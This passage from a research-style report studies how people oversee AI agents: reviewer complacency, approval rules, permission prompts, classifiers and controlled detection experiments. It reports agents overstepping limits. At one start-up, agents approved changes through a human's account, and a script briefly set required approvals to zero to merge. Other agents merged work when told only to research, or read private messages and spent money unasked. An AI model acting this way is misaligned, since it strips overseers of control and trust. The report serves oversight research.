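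Agents' work can also take more of a reviewer's time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that more review activity is associated with a higher chance of merging for human pull requests but a lower chance for agents' pull requests. An employer who bases the workload cap on human-written items may therefore set it too high.

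Open-source maintainers are in a harder position than an employer that can make its own agents wait, because strangers can send them any number of agent-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues record maintainers' concern about large numbers of poor contributions shifting the work of reviewing onto volunteers.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, made over about seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first tenth of reviews and their last.

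The rise in approval rates could reflect automation complacency, or it could be a sensible response to code that may have improved as the agents' developers released updates during the period. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule out the second explanation. They favour complacency because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. This is only moderate evidence, because people also have less to comment on when code gets better.

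Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests didn't get shorter, so a drop in length doesn't explain their rising approval. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found rising approval, but reviewers' comments didn't show the lower-effort language that its hypothesis predicted.

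The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of this may have been waiting rather than reading. An employer who wants to know how long checking takes should record when the overseer opens each item, as well as when it arrives and when the overseer decides.

Agarwal and colleagues find that more of the agents' work gets a human review, which they see as conflicting with the decline in scrutiny that Yu and colleagues report. Both findings could be true, because a project can require a review for every change while reviewers spend less effort on each one. A duty definition that requires only an approval would encourage this.

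Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing anyone who approves many agent changes in a row. Rotation is easy to justify, but streaks are a poor sign of carelessness when problems are rare. A careful reviewer who stops 2.3% of actions, the rate in the earlier example of 1,000 actions, has about a 31% chance of approving any given 50 actions in a row. A streak might justify adding a few seeded checks, but not reprimanding the reviewer.

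### Approvals without a known decision-maker

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of agent-driven work at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. The company merged 786 pull requests, and Manji links 657 of them to agents. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main version of the code needed approval from an account other than the author's.

Over the next two weeks, all 263 merges in the study's main count met this rule. But 71 of them, or 27%, relied solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had personally decided some of these approvals and left others to the agents, and nobody recorded which. GitHub shows all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

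The agents could also change the rules, because they used an account with administrator powers. On 29 September, before the stricter period began, an agent's script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Written instructions did not reliably stop the agents either. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Managers later wrote 45 standing corrections for the agents, but fully enforced only three with technical controls.

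A duty definition for agents that change code or pay out money should include a clause like this: "The overseer must approve from an account that no agent can use, and no agent may change the approval rules." This fits IMDA's preference for blocking a tool at the system level. Separate accounts aren't enough on GitHub, because an account that can open pull requests can also review them. Manji suggests requiring a code owner's approval and listing only people as code owners.

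The case also shows how far a workload can exceed what people can read. Manji's example of a typical agent-written pull request has 922 changed lines. Reading it at 500 lines an hour, the fastest pace in the Cisco advice, would take almost two hours. The company's two engineers had a median of 6.5 approvals on days when they approved any, and reading that many pull requests of this size would take about 12 hours. In practice, one engineer had agents read the changes and draft the reviews, checked the agents' findings, and then decided.

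That may be a reasonable way to work, but the approval should state what the reviewer actually did. Otherwise an auditor may assume the reviewer read every line when they only checked the agent's findings against real data. The same engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine even though the automated check had passed. Both engineers told Manji that reviews were useful when the reviewer compared the change with something outside it.

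The record of an approval can also leave out its condition. On 16 October one engineer approved two pull requests on the understanding that a fix would follow. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both without the fix. Similarly, the shop's employee should refuse a refund until the missing receipt arrives, instead of approving it with a note.

### How content moderation works

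Content moderators decide whether posts, pictures and videos break a platform's written policy. They review items that users have reported or software has flagged. A moderator can remove an item, restrict it, leave it alone or escalate it to a specialist, such as someone who knows the relevant language or law. Auditors then review a sample of the decisions, and users can appeal.

Platforms divide moderation between software and people in different ways. Automattic's *Digital Services Act*, a page from the company behind WordPress.com, describes automated tools that detect spam and prohibited material, and sets out the company's promise that a person will review every user report and appeal. Material the software misses therefore reaches a reviewer only if a user happens to report it.

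According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, content moderators often need to decide within about 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. Eight hours without a pause would allow 960 decisions at 30 seconds each, or 2,880 at 10 seconds. At this speed a moderator can recognise a familiar violation but has little time to investigate.

A moderation quota sets a minimum number of decisions, while the Cisco advice sets a maximum reading speed. A moderator who is running late therefore has to speed up, whereas a code reviewer has to leave some work for the next day. The shop's employee needs two minutes for each check, so if the shop paid a bonus for every request above 30 an hour, the employee could earn it only by shortening or skipping some checks.

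*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that files that later proved defective had received faster checks from fewer reviewers. This doesn't prove that speed caused the defects, since reviewers may hurry through files that look simple. But it fits the evidence on reading rates, and it gives employers no reason to pay for speed. A workload clause should set a maximum number of requests per hour and no minimum.

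### Appeals and the errors they reveal

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish data on their moderation. Platforms had to publish their first reports in a common format by late February 2026, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) noted. The format covers the number of moderators, median response times and the results of appeals, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The European Commission explains that platforms must also report the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. That requirement doesn't cover human decisions, so appeals are often the best public sign of how often moderators make mistakes.

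*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeal systems in the Act's first two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Those nearly 50 million reversals show that appeals are worth having. They do not mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong, because the rate covers only the decisions that users contested.

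Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 50 of the removals are mistakes. Users appeal 25 of the mistakes and win. They also appeal 58 correct removals and lose. The platform then reverses 25 of 83 appeals, or 30%, although only 5% of its removals were mistakes. If users appealed fewer correct removals, the reversal rate would rise without any change in moderation quality.

Appeals also reveal false alarms much better than misses. People object when a platform removes their post, but a harmful post that nobody reports will probably never lead to an appeal. Similarly, a customer will complain if the employee overseeing the refund agent refuses a valid claim, but not if the employee approves a false one. If the shop judged its employee by complaints alone, it would reward approving everything, so it also needs seeded checks to measure misses.

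An appeal is useful only if the person hearing it can see what the first reviewer saw. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms outside court, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in most cases about suspended accounts, platforms do not supply the content it needs to decide independently. Agents' traces can disappear too. Manji found that Claude Code, the coding agent at Bashi AI, deleted its session transcripts after about 30 days. A duty definition should require the employer to keep each trace at least until the deadline for complaints has passed.

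### Limits on distressing material

Moderators see violence, hate speech and sexual abuse among large amounts of harmless material. Overseers of most agents won't, but an agent that sorts abuse reports or medical complaints could expose its overseers to similar content.

The evidence on protecting moderators is limited. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which draws lessons from moderation for people who test AI systems, describes a study by Spence and colleagues. Moderators who talked to colleagues reported less distress, as did those who had mental health services available to them. Using those services was not significantly associated with lower distress, but the people who seek counselling may be the most distressed to begin with, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Likewise, moderators who are less distressed may find it easier to talk to colleagues.

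Access to help also depends on the type of contract. The same review describes a moderator without adequate health insurance who had to ask full-time employees for money to see a psychiatrist. Other moderators avoided the counsellors available to them because they feared traumatising the counsellor or didn't want to relive what they had seen.

Spence and colleagues' results concern support, not limits on exposure, so an employer can't use them to work out how many hours of such material are safe. An employer still has good reason to set a limit, because overseers would bear the risk while it waited for proof. A sensible clause would cap the time spent on distressing items, let overseers pass one on without penalty, and give them paid time to talk to colleagues. It should cover contractors on the same terms. The employer should regularly ask overseers how they are doing and change the cap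 if it isn't working.

### What each measure rewards

Each of the common measures can improve without any improvement in the review itself.

| Measure | How someone can score well without reviewing better | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found per thousand lines | Review code that contains more defects | Defects nobody found |
| Comments per review | Comment on style | Files read carefully without comment |
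| Approval from another account | Let an agent use that account | Whether a person decided |
| Decisions per hour | Decide before reading everything | Whether the decisions were right |
| Agreement with an auditor | Guess what the auditor would decide | Errors both people make |
| Reversals on appeal | Refuse or remove less | Harmful items that nobody reports |

The number of comments is a particularly doubtful measure, and a manager who sets a target for it will mostly just get more comments. Kononenko and colleagues found that reviews in which the reviewer commented more were slightly more likely to miss bugs. Rahman and colleagues found that files with later bugs had received somewhat more comments. Difficult code probably leads to both comments and bugs, so neither result means that commenting does harm.

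An audit can measure the overall error rate accurately and still be wrong about many individual decisions. Suppose a moderator gets 5% of decisions wrong, and the auditor recognises 60% of these errors but also marks 2% of the correct decisions as errors. The measured error rate is 4.9%, but about 39% of the decisions marked as errors were correct, and 40% of the real errors went unnoticed. The figure may be good enough for comparing months, but it would be a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

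Auditors can learn more if they decide each case without seeing the first person's decision. Suppose an employee and an auditor independently check the same refunds. The employee finds 12 false claims and the auditor finds 10, including 8 that the employee also found. This suggests that the employee detects about 80% of false claims. If so, there were about 15 in total, including about one that neither person found.

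This estimate assumes that the auditor's finds are a fair sample of all the false claims. If neither the overseer nor the auditor can recognise a forged receipt, the refunds could include 30 of them and the estimate would still be 15. The shop can test for this by planting forged receipts of its own. For problems that neither person knows how to recognise, it needs a different check, such as comparing the refunds with the warehouse's record of returned goods.

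## Controlled tests of people checking AI agents

In several recent experiments, researchers showed people an AI agent's work that contained known errors or dangerous actions, and counted how many they caught.

### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement for a coding agent. With manual permissions, Claude Code prompts the user to approve actions. In auto mode, software called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it labels dangerous.

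Anthropic tested whether auto mode's classifier was at least as safe as a typical user. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

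Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the two had missed commands independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 that got past the classifier. They may have caught fewer because those commands also looked less alarming to people. An employer who puts a person behind an automated check should therefore measure what the person adds instead of estimating it by multiplying the two miss rates.

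People also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random, so the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. A workload clause capping sessions at 50 prompts would not have made this kind of approval reliable, because about five in six dangerous commands got through even early in a session.

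The 13.6% figure is hard to apply elsewhere because of the study's design. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and approving the command did no harm because the study changed only the text they saw. Testers who assumed that the test environment held nothing valuable had little reason to read closely, so people protecting their own files might do better. People outside the study might also do worse, because people usually take more care when they know they're being evaluated, and less obvious dangers would be harder to spot.

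Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that one tester in seven read every prompt or that every tester read about one prompt in seven. An employer should look for careful people in the first case and change the job in the second. Planting several commands in each session would have helped distinguish these cases, and an employer's own seeded checks can do the same over a few weeks.

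Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the people or the classifier in this experiment. That matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic was also about to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a good result. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance.

For a duty definition, the study's most important limitation is that the testers had coding work to do and didn't know the study was about their approvals. A person whose main duty was to refuse dangerous commands, and who had a list of signs to look for, might catch many more, but Anthropic did not test this.

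The company still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on. Claude Code also returns to manual approvals when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People therefore still make some of the most serious decisions, and this evidence suggests that a bare approval prompt is a poor way to present them.

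### Fewer prompts and rules set in advance

An employer could try sending fewer prompts if they wear people out. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a fictional day. The assistant took 18 actions. The day's goals required 11, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

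One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaches, to the group to decide. The third group first set its own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
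|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaches blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people block more overreaches. The group with 10 prompts blocked slightly fewer, though the difference could easily be chance. Overreaches made up 70% of the prompts that group saw, compared with 39% for the group with 18, which should have made them easier to catch if the prevalence effect applied. The study took people about 11 minutes, so few can have been tired. Cutting prompts may help more over a full working day, but Yan's results give no reason to rely on it alone.

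The people who wrote their own rules did worst. After adjustment, the share of overreaches they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the first group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaches they saw. Of the 148 overreaches that went ahead in this group, they approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

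It isn't clear why they approved so many. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but they didn't report feeling more in control than the other groups. The groups differed in several ways at once, and Yan added people to the third group after random assignment ended. An analysis of the original random sample gave a similar result.

Going beyond the request may not always be harmful. Many travellers would welcome the assistant calling the airport to confirm the flight, and 30 of 34 people in the first group allowed it. Excluding that call, the first group approved 32% of the overreaches and the third group approved 61% of those it saw, so the pattern holds.

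People also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, they said how the assistant should treat some example actions. The third group later received prompts for 56 overreaches they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

An approval clause that contains only "ask the overseer" postpones the decision to a moment when the overseer may be more lenient. The clause should also specify when to refuse. For the refund agent, "ask before paying a refund to a different card" is weaker than "refuse any refund to a card that did not pay for the order". If the shop wants no exceptions, it can block those refunds in the software so that the employee isn't prompted.

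Yan's first group blocked about 60% of the overreaches, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The difference could be because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, because overreaches were common, or because participants had just answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. An employer therefore can't assume that a detection rate from one set-up will hold in another.

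### Code that passes its tests but is wrong

Anthropic and Yan recorded what people approved. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also recorded how people tried to check the agent's work. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent.

The agent's code was correct on two of the tasks. On two others it had a visible defect, which made the automated checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. On the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but still passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

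One task was to total a customer's charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily have exposed this error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have exposed it, because the code would have returned $50 instead of zero.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they were usually confident that the code was right. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

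| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop was between making any check and making a relevant one. Many people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. Under a clause that said "review the code before accepting it", all 65 attempts would have counted as compliant.

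Participants resolved the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they produced evidence that could expose it, and in 2 of the 36 cases where they didn't. This is the best support in these experiments for a clause that requires a specific piece of evidence. It doesn't show that everyone would do as well if required to produce that evidence, because the people who thought of the right test were probably better programmers to begin with.

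In five cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant. The overseer therefore needs enough skill to interpret the evidence. Participants who rated themselves beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers only 57%. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Even so, an employer choosing an overseer for the refund agent should value knowledge of refunds over experience with agents.

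Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, report similar overconfidence. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, statements that should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally sure in both cases. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall, so an overseer who has read an agent's explanation hasn't necessarily checked the agent's work.

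#### Time, activity and feedback

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time came after the discovery, because people who found a defect then had to fix it and test the fix. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that employers should require overseers to spend a minimum time on each item.

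The times are more useful for setting a workload limit. If an employer times its overseers while they are missing most of the problems, it will get a low average and set the limit too high. It should time only checks that covered all the required evidence, including some that led to a correction.

Measuring activity would be even worse. Participants typed nothing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved the defect and 43% where they missed it, possibly because they were reading and thinking. Scoring overseers on keyboard use could therefore penalize the more careful ones. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure either.

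People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a slightly better indicator of whether they had resolved a defect. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they resolved. An employer could ask overseers to flag items they checked less thoroughly than usual, and send those to a colleague. This would probably stop working if managers used the flags in appraisals.

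A visible failure may make people check the next item more closely, but perhaps only that one. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, silent defects that came after a visible failure were no more likely to be caught than those that came before one. It is plausible that the effect fades this quickly, but a larger test is needed before anyone schedules seeded checks around it.

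The effect of feedback seems to have lasted longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They had resolved 28% of the silent defects in that round, and resolved 51% in the next. About nine in ten went beyond the required checks in both rounds, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing better tests and understanding the results. Some of it may have come from practice, since every participant got the feedback. Showing overseers exactly what they missed is still easy enough to be worth trying.

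### A clearer trace with the same number of missed errors

An employer could also make the trace easier to read without changing the instructions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

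In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the existing trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. On another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, though the browser showed only two.

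The second study compared three formats for summarising an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each format was used with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to easier questions.

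People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process is a poor test of an answer, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get one step wrong. The refund agent might look up the wrong order, then read the returns policy and calculate the refund for that order correctly.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace, with links from each requirement to the relevant step. They compared this version with the original on tasks where half of the agent's answers were wrong:

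| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people had rejected with the original trace.

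With only 12 participants, even the time saving is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The rise in misplaced confidence is a little better supported but could be very small. The researchers wrote the new annotations by hand, following the agent's own account. If that account wrongly described a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick beside it, and the researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

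A duty definition shouldn't let an overseer rely on ticks based on the agent's own account. The list of assumptions is more promising, because participants praised it and some in the second study used it to find errors. A duty definition could require the overseer to accept or reject each assumption before approving the result. No participant in these studies had to do that, so its effect is unknown.

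Participants tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere. They could also use the web, and many repeated the agent's task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use. An employer who wants overseers to redo part of the work should therefore specify which part and allow time for it.

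### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Some errors start outside the agent, for example with dark patterns. These are web designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern on each. Their 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing the other eight. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

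Tang and colleagues write that people avoided the trap more often when watching the agent on 14 of the 16 sites, but their table shows improvements on ten, ties on four and declines on two. The biggest improvement was for pre-ticked boxes, where 33% of people avoided the trap alone and 80% did when watching the agent. For pages that misled people into thinking they had to register, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Each percentage is based on only about ten or twelve people.

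Much of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, and so avoided traps they hadn't noticed. They reported noticing fewer dark patterns when they watched the agent than when they worked alone. Every site contained a trap, so the study couldn't measure how often the same caution would stop harmless work.

Participants also looked mainly at what the agent was looking at. One said of the product the agent chose, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions and often missed something. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

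Pausing to ask for confirmation did not solve this. In an earlier phase without a supervisor, Operator had paused to ask on five of the sites. When people supervised it on those sites, they avoided the trap between 25% and 82% of the time.

The duty definition for the refund agent should therefore require the employee to look beyond the page the agent has opened. The customer's full list of orders would reveal that the agent had picked the wrong one, but a closer look at that order might not. Tang and colleagues did not test an instruction like this, and it would give the employee more to read in every case.

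### Other work while the agent runs

Two experiments tested ways to make it easier for people to do other work while an agent runs. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people arithmetic problems as their main task while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. The system they tested, also called Sidekick, shows the agent's state in a small window that turns from green to yellow, orange and red as consecutive errors build up, and it pauses the agent at red. When the person returns to the agent's work, Sidekick plays a summary of what happened while they were away.

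People who used Sidekick did better on the two tasks combined than people who received text updates, either in a chat or in a small window, and their arithmetic didn't suffer. This is good evidence that an alert can let overseers do some secondary work, at least when the failures are ones that software can recognise, such as a click that changes nothing. But if the software judges a wrong entry to be correct, the window stays green. An employer should plant some errors of that kind before letting overseers depend on the colours.

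*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested Sidecar, which keeps people on the same task while the agent works. Participants rated how fragmented their attention was at a median of 3.0 with Sidecar and 6.0 without it, and felt they made more progress with it. One described the usual arrangement as "constantly checking". These results are self-reported, so they don't show whether anyone caught more errors. They are a modest reason to choose secondary tasks related to the main one, such as reading a customer's earlier complaints while the agent prepares the refund.

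### Wording that requires evidence

People given only a vague oversight role tend to fall back on work they already know. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to plan how to oversee an AI that grades students' tests. Most first planned to grade every test themselves and compare the results. Some later proposed focusing on extreme or borderline marks. Regrading every test might catch many errors, but it leaves little reason to use the AI, and an employer who expects a quick check won't have allowed time for it.

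The shop's definition could replace "review the refund" with this: "Open the payment record. Enter the amount the customer paid and the total already refunded. Refuse the request if the new refund would take the total above the amount paid." These two figures will expose a double refund and give an auditor something to verify. The employee must take both from the payment system, because copying them from the agent's summary would repeat any mistake the agent made.

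An employee following this clause would not catch a refund for goods that were never returned. To catch one, the employee needs further evidence, such as the warehouse's record of the return. Every other serious failure the shop can foresee also needs its own evidence. Each added check takes time, so the shop has to lower the hourly cap or leave out the checks that prevent the least damage. The employee should also be free to refuse or escalate a request that passes every listed check but still looks wrong.

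The competence clause should likewise require a demonstration. Six months' experience with AI agents would have been a poor predictor of who found the silent defects. It would be better to require the employee to review ten past refunds, some of them wrong, and explain which ones the shop should have refused and why. The shop can set the pass mark after seeing how its experienced staff do on the same test.

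None of the three main studies, by Anthropic, Dissanayake and colleagues, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, compared one written duty definition with another. Yan's and Tang and colleagues' experiments didn't either. The case for requiring specific evidence is inferred from how people failed, and a direct test could still show that overseers fill in the boxes without thinking.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run with Anthropic's method. One group of testers would be told to "review each command before approving it". The other would have to write down what each command would delete, change or send elsewhere. If the second instruction doubled the detection rate from 13.6% to about 27%, a test with about 140 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 20%, it would need about 530 in each group, for a total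 close to the number of testers Anthropic hired. The researchers should also record how long each approval takes and how many harmless commands people refuse, since an employer would have to pay for both.

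## What overseers of AI agents do in practice

Participants in experiments generally deal with each prompt or task as it comes, but people who use agents at work can also turn the prompts off, write rules that answer them automatically, or ignore the agent until it has finished. Most of the evidence on what people do at work is about software developers, who usually oversee an agent while relying on it for their own work.

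### Approved actions and rejected plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It may be right, since testers in its own experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But the approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, because a careful reviewer of a usually reliable agent also rejects very little.

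Users may reject plans more often than single actions partly because a plan contains many actions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of actions and judges each action in a plan as they would in a prompt. If the objections are independent, a plan with 16 actions has about a 39% chance of containing at least one the user objects to. Users may also reject a harmless plan because reading it gave them a better idea, which wastes little work because the agent hasn't started.

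The figures therefore don't prove that people read plans more carefully. But users reject plans 13 times as often as actions, so an overseer with limited attention can probably change more by focusing on plans. Someone still has to check that the agent kept to the plan.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, though it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere.

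Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A safer way to avoid prompts, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do less damage. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do, while turning off the checks takes one setting.

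A duty definition should say who may create a standing approval and how broad it may be. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, limits each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and advises against approving all future operations of one type. By that standard, a rule allowing every Python program is far too broad. The shop could let its employee approve in advance any refunds under $20 to the original card until Friday, but the software shouldn't offer a button that approves all future refunds.

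### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions from real work in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

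Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at least that severe which the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, where a classifier checks each action, the figure was 2.4%. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the systems flag manual or auto mode sessions. If they flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would turn up in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. If they flag both kinds equally often, auto mode would look better.

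Users also chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will offer more opportunities for serious harm, however well people check. Manual sessions may also include commands that a broad rule allowed without anyone seeing them. The comparison offers some reassurance that auto mode isn't much more dangerous than what people did before, but it can't show that the classifier caused the difference. Randomly assigning similar tasks to the two modes would test that better.

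### How people say they handle permission requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same habits were common. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permission, and their answers could overlap:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
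| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |

The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how careful they are. The answers still suggest that many overseers already sort requests by risk and have to do it in their heads. The shop could do some of this sorting for its employee by displaying refunds to a new card differently from ordinary refunds.

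Several people in the interviews blamed the number of requests or a deadline. One said that if they had three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may come from fatigue or a need to keep moving. If the shop's software learned from its employee's past decisions, it could keep granting refunds like those the employee approved in a rush.

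A permission can also allow more than the person intended. One participant gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. It had stayed within its permissions, so checking permissions alone would have found nothing wrong.

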